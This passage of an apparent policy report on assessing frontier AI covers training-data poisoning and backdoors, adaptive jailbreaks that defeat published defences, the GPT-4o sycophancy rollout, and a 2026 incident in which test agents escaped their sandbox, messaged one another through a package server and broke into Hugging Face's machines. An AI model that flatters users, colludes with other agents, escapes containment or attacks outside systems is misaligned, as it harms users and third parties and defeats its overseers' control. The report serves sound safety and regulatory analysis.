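Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned pretrained models through realistic post-training, which might remove the backdoor, so their experiments do not show that 250 web pages can take over a frontier model. Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is mixed. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but had not planted them during pretraining. In the language experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

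The planted behaviours were also very simple. An agent that works normally for months and then quietly copies files for one customer would have to learn much more than to write gibberish, and may need many more examples. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first.

The third gap is size. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens of training data, roughly 42 times as much as the largest collection in the experiment. Extrapolating that far is not absurd, because the required number of documents hardly changed across the experiment's 43-fold range, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

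Souly and colleagues go further and conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because developers collect data from more places while the attacker needs the same number of poisoned pages. This seems right if developers filter as they did before. Frontier developers may filter more carefully than a research team that mixes poisoned documents straight into its data, and an attacker also has to get the pages into the collection. But the attacker needs only 250 pages, and an earlier estimate, which Souly and colleagues cite, was that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one typical public training collection. That share is more than a thousand times what the 13-billion-parameter model needed.

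### Searching the data for poison

An assessor could read a random sample of the training data before pretraining starts. Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens, so that 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, and that 250 of these are poisoned. In a random sample of one million documents, each poisoned document has a 1 in 260 chance of appearing. The chance of getting at least one is

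1 − (1 − 1/260)²⁵⁰ ≈ 62%.

Even if the assessor recognised every poisoned document he saw, he would have only a 62% chance of finding any. If he recognised only half of them, that chance would fall to about 38%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, he would need a sample of about 3.1 million documents. People couldn't read that many by hand, since even one million at a minute each would take one person about eight years.

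The sample would also have to grow with the collection. If the developer used 26 trillion tokens and the attacker still needed only 250 documents, a sample of one million documents would have less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. Sampling works well for measuring common problems, such as how many documents contain phone numbers, but poorly for finding rare ones, such as poisoning that needs only 250 documents.

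Software can scan every document instead. With one false alarm per 10,000 harmless documents, a scan of 260 million would wrongly flag about 26,000, which ten people could check in roughly a week. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a plausible tutorial with a subtle security flaw is much harder. Souly and colleagues also cite work in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data, so even a perfect search for bad responses would have missed the poison.

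Checking where data came from helps with one kind of poisoning. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses rather than the pages themselves, and an attacker may gain control of a page after the publisher lists it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers supply a hash of each page so that developers can detect whether its content has changed.

The defender has one advantage against data poisoning, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model for as long as it likes. This advantage shrinks if the developer has a deadline, but a required assessment could restore some of it. With hostile inputs, the developer builds the model first and the attacker can then choose inputs to use against it.

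### Why fixed tests make models look safe

The easiest way to test a model against hostile inputs is to run a fixed collection of known attacks and count how many succeed. Developers can repeat the test after every update to see whether an old weakness has returned. But the collection is often public, and defenders may have used it or similar attacks to build the defence, so a model that refuses every prompt in it may still fail against new attacks.

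A real attacker can study the defence and change his approach until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences in this way, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used several kinds of software that improved the attacks automatically, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Adaptive attacks gave very different results:

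| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate filter | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know | 2 | 76–95% for one, every case tested for the other |

One of the trained defences let through 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but 96% of adaptive attacks on the same kind of task. An assessor who allowed an attack success rate of up to 5% would have passed the defence on the first test and failed it on the second, even though the model was the same in both.

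Secrecy provided limited protection. For one defence that relied on a hidden check, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% with full knowledge. A developer might therefore gain something from keeping its defences secret, but an assessor should test them with the secret revealed, since former employees or a leak could expose it.

People still outperformed automated search on a selected group of scenarios, breaking all of them while the search broke 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. But real attackers also work in parallel, so testing with a crowd may be more realistic.

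These success rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in daily use. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. When they attacked filters, their software also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider might not have. Most of the defences were research proposals or add-on filters, whereas a company may combine several layers of defence around a frontier model. The team reported that their attacks still worked against multiple filters combined, but they consider filters worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

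Test scores can also be wrong. Evaluators often have another model judge whether an answer was harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled by the same text used in the attack. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. When a decision might delay a model for months, an assessor should do the same and also check some of the attacks that appeared to fail.

### Small chances and many attempts

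An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and more than 99% after 500. If a developer reports that its model resists 99% of attacks, one person who keeps trying may still be able to break it in an afternoon.

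Attempts are rarely independent. A hundred versions of one request may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance of success than the formula gives.

Developers can respond by limiting attempts. If a company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 1% success rate per request has about a 10% chance of success per account, and he has to open a new account to keep trying. Such limits don't protect a model with downloadable weights, which he can run on his own computer as often as he likes.

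A jailbreaker whose attempts succeed 1% of the time may need many tries, but an attacker using indirect prompt injection can hide text on a popular web page once and have many assistants read it. If 100,000 people's assistants visit the hotel's page and the attack works on 1% of them, about 1,000 people have their email forwarded.

### Whether safeguards are improving

The best public evidence on frontier systems comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers try to break companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers these jailbreaks extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

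The effort required to jailbreak a system had risen a great deal in at least one case. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first. He needed more than seven hours to jailbreak the second and had to develop a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. The UK government's news release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the change between the two systems as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

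The improvement is real, but it applies to two systems and the type of misuse that companies defend against most heavily. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) put the effort at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not reliably more robust. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. The institute thinks robustness mostly reflects how much work a company has put into its safeguards.

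This gives some support to both sides of the argument about slowing down. If models don't become more robust just by becoming more capable, waiting for a more capable model won't solve the problem, and a rule could force companies to do work they might otherwise skip. But if a few months of engineering can raise the effort an attack takes 40-fold, a developer that fails a test may need only a short delay before trying again.

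The results from 2026 are also mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, after six hours of work, testers from the UK institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

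The six-hour and seven-hour figures concern different kinds of misuse, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards have weakened. If other forbidden content took about ten minutes in 2025, six hours for cyber requests may mean that strong safeguards have spread beyond biology, though one test of one model can't establish this. The time also depends on the testers' skill and tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As attack tools improve, a model with better safeguards may take no longer to jailbreak.

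The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better in pre-release testing. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones.

*Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of successful attacks thus fell from 41% to 8.5%. The tests include both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks, and OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. OpenAI also claims in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones.

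This progress offers less protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed more than 99% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 59% of the time against Astra. An attacker who gave up quickly would often fail against Astra, but one who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. These calculations are only illustrative, because OpenAI's figures are averages over different requests, some of which may be much harder to get through than others. OpenAI also produced the figures itself, so outside testers should repeat the comparison with attacks designed for the newer model.

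The best-defended AI systems are becoming more robust. Casual misuse of them is getting harder, which may prevent a lot of harm because most would-be attackers are not experts with a day to spend on an attack. There is much weaker evidence that these systems can resist skilled, persistent attackers.

### Thresholds when every model can be broken

No frontier model would pass a requirement that it be impossible to jailbreak. A regulator could instead set conditions on how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, how quickly the developer repairs them, and how much harm a successful attack could do.

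Cost is the easiest of these to measure. The regulator could give a team of experts full information about the defences and a fixed number of hours, and fail the model if they find a universal jailbreak in that time. At an assumed $300 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $2,100. That cost would deter a casual attacker but not an organised criminal group. A limit of 1,000 hours would deter many more people, but every system in the UK institute's 2025 comparison would have failed it on the first day, so in the short term it would be close to a ban. The regulator might start with a lower limit and raise it as safeguards improve, or apply the high limit only to the most dangerous requests.

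Repair matters because a weakness does most of its damage between the moment attackers find it and the moment the developer closes it. Suppose attackers need *B* hours to find a new jailbreak, the developer needs *R* hours to notice and block it, and the attackers then start again. A working jailbreak will exist for a share *R*/(*B* + *R*) of the time:

| Time to find a jailbreak | Repair in 24 hours | Repair in 1 hour |
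|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 86% |
| 7 hours | 77% | 13% |
| 70 hours | 26% | 1% |

The 40-fold improvement in the first two rows still leaves the model vulnerable most of the time if repairs take a day, but it removes most of the exposure if they take an hour. A rule based only on the time to find a jailbreak would not account for this difference.

Developers can fix vulnerabilities quickly once they know about them. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which allowed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). But the testers had reported the vulnerabilities. A criminal would keep them secret, and *R* might then be weeks. The calculation is also too favourable if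 a repair blocks one jailbreak but leaves close variants working. A regulator could test for this by giving the same team another day after each repair.

Open-weight models have no repair time to measure, because developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. People can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any filters. Assessors should therefore assume that an open-weight model's safeguards will fail, and examine what it could do without them. Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models remain useful. The UK institute estimated in 2026 that recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the leading models could give defenders those months to prepare, a period the institute calls an adaptation buffer.

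The severity of a successful attack depends on what the model knows and what it is allowed to do. A jailbreak that produces an insulting poem hardly justifies delaying development, but one that gives competent help with a biological weapon might, even if it takes an expert a month to find. Developers can reduce severity without making the model more robust. For example, the system could prevent the assistant that reads the hotel's page from forwarding any email until the user confirms it. The hidden text might still fool the model, but the user would see a strange request and could refuse it. Confirming each message is less convenient, and users who confirm 50 a day may stop reading them. An assessor should therefore test the whole system with its confirmations and permissions in place, and with people as busy as its real users.

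To meet the conditions for poisoned training data, a developer would have to scan all the data before pretraining, check its sources, and record what the scan flagged and why reviewers kept it. If the developer discovered a group of poisoned documents halfway through a training run, it could pause the run, remove them and test the latest copy of the weights. It might not have to start again, since further training on clean data may weaken the planted behaviour, but it should have to show that the behaviour has gone.

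A failed jailbreak test could well justify delaying a model's release. It might also justify delaying some internal use, because agents inside the company also read web pages and outside code, and may have permission to change the software that trains the next model. It would rarely justify delaying the next model's pretraining, because the developer adds most safeguards after pretraining and can improve them in the meantime.

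## Identifying unanticipated social and technological consequences

Unlike testers who look for a leaked address, a hidden loyalty or a jailbreak, people who look for unplanned social and technological consequences start without a rough idea of what they are looking for. Some of these consequences are much easier to think of than others, though.

### Three kinds of unanticipated consequence

Suppose a company sells schools an AI homework assistant. Pupils stop practising, so their essays get worse. Almost any teacher could have predicted this, but the company tested only whether the assistant's answers were correct. The assistant also gives low marks to essays in regional dialect. An engineer had warned about this, but the managers went ahead anyway to meet a delivery date. Three years later, the government introduces an exam that happens to reward the style the assistant teaches, and pupils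 at schools that couldn't afford it fall behind.

The company could have foreseen the worse essays but did not look for them. It foresaw the unfair marking and ignored it. It could not have foreseen the exam's effect, because that effect depended on a decision nobody had made yet.

Better assessment can reduce only the harms that a company could have foreseen but did not look for. When managers ignore a warning, another study is unlikely to help, and someone else needs the authority to stop the release. When nobody could have foreseen the harm, the company can only try to notice it early and make the product easy to change or withdraw.

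These cases are often hard to tell apart. A team that works with 50 teachers for a month will foresee more than a team that works for an afternoon without consulting any teachers. People also tend to think a harm was obvious all along once it has happened. An investigator should therefore check what the company, its users and its critics wrote beforehand.

### Merton on why people fail to foresee consequences

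The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of failures to foresee consequences in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). He described five causes of these failures and stressed that unforeseen consequences need not be bad.

One reason people fail to anticipate consequences is ignorance. Merton points out that people often have to act before they know enough, and that anyone who tried to work out every consequence of an action would have no time for anything else. Another reason is error, such as assuming that an approach will work again because it has worked before. People may also want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow, which Merton calls the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may not consider the consequences because their basic values require the action. His example is the Protestants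 who worked hard and saved as a religious duty, and whose resulting wealth then weakened their religious discipline.

The last cause is that a public prediction can change what people do. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Merton thought this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend Marx had described.

More research helps with ignorance and error but less with interests and values, because a manager racing a rival, or a researcher who believes that every month of delay leads to more deaths, may never ask for the research. This is a good reason to have someone outside the team do the assessment.

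Merton's last cause makes it hard to judge any method of foresight by its record. If the company warns schools that pupils will practise writing less, and teachers respond by bringing back handwritten essays, the warning will look wrong because it helped teachers prevent the problem.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a developer who wants to know the consequences faces a timing problem. People can easily change a new technology but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described this dilemma in 1980. Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma* calls its two halves an information problem and a power problem. A school can cancel the homework assistant in the first month without much trouble. After ten years, it may have sold its textbooks,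 and its younger teachers may never have worked without the assistant.

The dilemma gives developers a reason to act early, while changes are easier to make. But it also means that assessments before release have to predict effects when people know least about them.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, favoured decisions that people could reverse or correct, so that they could still control a technology once it was in wide use, over trying to predict its effects better. In his case studies, competition, long lead times and large scale all made mature technologies less flexible, and all three are prominent in frontier AI. By his standard, offering a model through an online service, with the previous version ready to replace it, is much safer than publishing weights that nobody can recall.

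*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about time looks doubtful for chatbots, because developers update them every few months while hundreds of millions of people use them. Developers can therefore learn about many effects while the model is still easy to change.

### Technology assessment and scenario exercises

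A technology assessment team, often working for a parliament, spends months reading research and interviewing experts, companies and officials. It then reports on whom the technology may affect and what the government could do. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and several European parliaments still have similar bodies. The method suits effects that follow from existing institutions, such as jobs a technology may replace or laws it may not fit. A team assessing the homework assistant would probably have heard from teachers that pupils might stop practising.

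Technology assessment reports are hard to score for accuracy because they usually describe possible effects and policy options without giving probabilities. They are also slow to produce. If a report on a frontier model takes a year, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the report is published. Technology assessment therefore seems better suited to studying a use of AI, such as tutoring, than to studying each new model.

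In a scenario exercise, participants write several detailed stories about the future and work out what they would do in each. This can show how one effect leads to another, which they might miss if they listed risks separately. In the best-known success, planners at the oil company Shell considered a sharp rise in the price of oil before the 1973 crisis. The example is weak evidence for the method because people retell successes and forget the scenarios that came to nothing.

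Readers can also easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would later say that each was closest to reality. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario with rapid progress. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario, then reworded its report after readers objected. An expected share of the panel is different from a probability. If all the experts were certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, they would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

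### How well experts have forecast AI progress

In a structured forecast, the organisers write questions with a deadline and a precise rule for settling the answer. Participants give probabilities, often read each other's reasons and revise their answers, and the organisers later compare the forecasts with what happened. The method works only for effects that someone has thought to ask about and can measure, but its record is far better documented than those of the other methods.

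In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. By 2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or contests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU), understanding of long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened:

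| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table may make them look worse than they were, because the four outcomes are related. Someone who underestimated how fast language models in general would improve would probably get all four wrong.

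An assessor can't correct for this by assuming that all technology will advance faster than experts expect, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air by industrial plants in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it also failed to beat the algorithm. An assessor predicting what next year's models will be able to do should therefore start from the trend and ask experts mainly why it might break. These results don't help an assessor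 decide whose warnings about the distant future to believe, because accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk.

More recent surveys suggest that experts still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader commented on the article that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three, so the experts' forecast was off by only a few problems.

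The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is harder to dismiss. It includes forecasts of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks a model can complete reliably by the time a human expert would need for them. At 80% reliability, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. More than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert had expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks. The 264 experts and superforecasters who had also taken part the previous summer had, on average, raised their estimates of AI's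 impact by 2040, superforecasters by more than experts.

A median also hides a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings of AI companies' leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Todd writes about AI for a living and had himself predicted fast progress, but he says his own forecasts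 were also too slow.

### Forecasts of social effects

People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks than on the effects of AI on society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people made predictions for 2025. The questions came from a scenario-like view of the future, in which AI automates AI research, capabilities surge and serious risks follow. Most of the participants worked or studied in AI, expected very rapid progress and worried about catastrophe. These were some of their median forecasts:

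| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on professional cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

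Survey respondents were almost exactly right about mathematics but expected only about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. An outdated starting figure in the survey partly explains the revenue error. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had thought that models would not give people without expertise much help in making such weapons.

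Revenue and risk ratings are fairly easy to define, but it is much harder to write a forecasting question about whether pupils are losing the habit of thinking for themselves. Precise questions can also miss closely related events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

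AI models may soon make forecasting much cheaper, so an assessor could ask for thousands of forecasts about a planned release. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and that a July analysis suggested AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on one set of questions.

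However, an assessor mostly needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a company takes a certain step. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts thought in November 2026 that AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show whether the step causes the outcome. Schools that buy the homework assistant may do better next year because they have more money, and a forecaster could predict this correctly without knowing whether the assistant helps.

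### Asking the people affected

Developers can also use interviews, surveys or longer meetings to ask people how a product is likely to affect them. Denmark has used a thorough version since the 1980s, in which a small group of ordinary citizens questions experts for several days and then writes a report. Consultation works well for finding effects on daily life and disagreements about what matters, but less well for finding technical failures or effects that nobody has experienced yet.

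Surveys show that experts and the public disagree about some of AI's likely social consequences. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to become worse at them. About two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. It will take years to find out who is right, but an assessor who asked only experts would probably give too little attention to the risk that AI will make people worse at difficult decisions.

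A developer should also consult people who do not use the product, because they may notice harms that users overlook. Someone who spends all night talking to a chatbot may be delighted with it, even though his wife can see that he is losing sleep.

### Pilots, staged release and early usage

In a pilot, a small number of people use the product before everyone else does. Companies often run pilots as A/B tests, which compare users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. In a staged release, the company gives the product to more people in steps and stops if something goes wrong. After release, it can study early usage through complaints, surveys and samples of conversations. All of these methods can reveal behaviour that nobody imagined, because real people are using the product. This is partly why the economist Joshua Gans prefers experiments to a pause.

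Pilots tend to miss rare effects. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, a one-week pilot with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including a single case. Among 500 million users, there would be about 5,000 cases a week. Pilots also miss slow effects. A one-week pilot of a homework assistant would not show that essays get worse over a year. Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the product. For example, a school might ignore a few pupils who use an assistant but change its exams once they all do.

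A staged release could reveal some of these effects, but only if each stage lasts long enough. If essays take six months to get noticeably worse, a two-week stage will not show the decline. Requiring six-month stages would considerably slow the spread of AI products, though developers could continue their research in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One OpenAI release shows how a social harm can get past most of these checks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company came to release the update.

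In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe or popular with users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed its use of newer data and memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable.

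The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. None of the tests for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

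OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length before launch. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

A bigger A/B test would not have helped much, because users' immediate approval was the wrong measure. Users rate a flattering answer well on the day, regardless of how it affects them over the following month. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. That focus is close to Merton's immediacy of interest, and OpenAI's reliance on tests that had worked for earlier updates resembles his account of error.

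Studying early usage worked much better. OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By Collingridge's standard this was a fairly good outcome, because OpenAI still had the old version and could quickly replace the new one. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people could have talked to the sycophantic model in those few days.

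The decision to release GPT-4o became harder to reverse once people were using it. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored access for paying customers within days. Some had become attached to the model, though it had been available for only about 15 months.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so even when its only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early test phase for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even small updates. Being willing to block a launch based on testers' impressions may matter more than the sycophancy tests, because testers could also notice problems that OpenAI has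 not yet named.

OpenAI could have foreseen most of the harm but did not look for it. Its own rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, people had also been reporting that ChatGPT reinforced some users' delusions, and the update made this much worse. OpenAI also disregarded a tester warning that something felt off, though this was too vague to count as a prediction that the model would encourage delusions. These conclusions rest largely on the company's own account of what its staff knew. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which followed press reports of users who spiralled after talking to chatbots, compares such statements with the company's actions.

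Testers could have checked for sycophancy by giving the old and new versions several hundred messages in which the user was plainly wrong or about to do something rash, and comparing how often each version agreed. This would probably have taken only days, and nobody urgently needed the update.

### Whether a list of imagined harms gives false assurance

A company that has checked a list of 60 possible harms may feel safer than it is. Its managers may assume the list covers every risk, and its testers may stop paying attention to anything that isn't on it. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI put through automated tests, expert reviews and a trial with users. OpenAI later said it had still missed an important problem.

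Defenders of lists of possible harms can argue that they help people recognise a harm sooner, even if they don't prevent it. Someone who has already thought about sycophancy will recognise it in the first few complaints, which might otherwise be filed under "tone". Likewise, a company that has considered how an agent might escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, can decide beforehand which activity to monitor and who may shut the agents down.

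The reply is convincing only if someone acts on the list after release. OpenAI knew about sycophancy in general, but its release tests did not measure it, and the company still needed a weekend to recognise the problem. For each harm, a developer should therefore name a sign of it, a person who watches for that sign, and a level at which that person must act. For sycophancy, the sign could be how often the model supports a plainly bad plan in a daily sample of conversations.

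Assessors can also estimate how many harms they have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 40 harms, the other lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 harms, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any other harm, it found about 30% of all harms, so the total is about 100. Together the teams found 58, so they missed about 42. The real number is probably higher, because people with similar backgrounds tend to think of the same harms and overlook the same ones. A developer could reduce this problem by including teachers, nurses or fraud investigators on one team.

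No developer can show that it has anticipated every consequence of a model, but a regulator could require two separate teams, both including people from outside the company, to search for unanticipated consequences for a fixed period, such as four weeks. The teams could do most of this work during training, so the search might not delay release. The search should be longer for a model with downloadable weights, because recognising a harm quickly is much less useful when nobody can withdraw the model.

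## Cyber consequences that appeared during testing

Testing a model for dangers can itself do harm. To find out how well a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, and they usually switch off its safeguards so that refusals don't hide its abilities. These tests are safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during such tests, and agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute tried to deceive real people.

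### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters.

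OpenAI assumed that the agents could not reach the internet or one another, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server, which was connected to the internet. The agents left messages for one another on this server and found previously unknown flaws in its software that let them reach the internet through it. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

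Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The two companies' records match. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account where the agents had stored stolen data.

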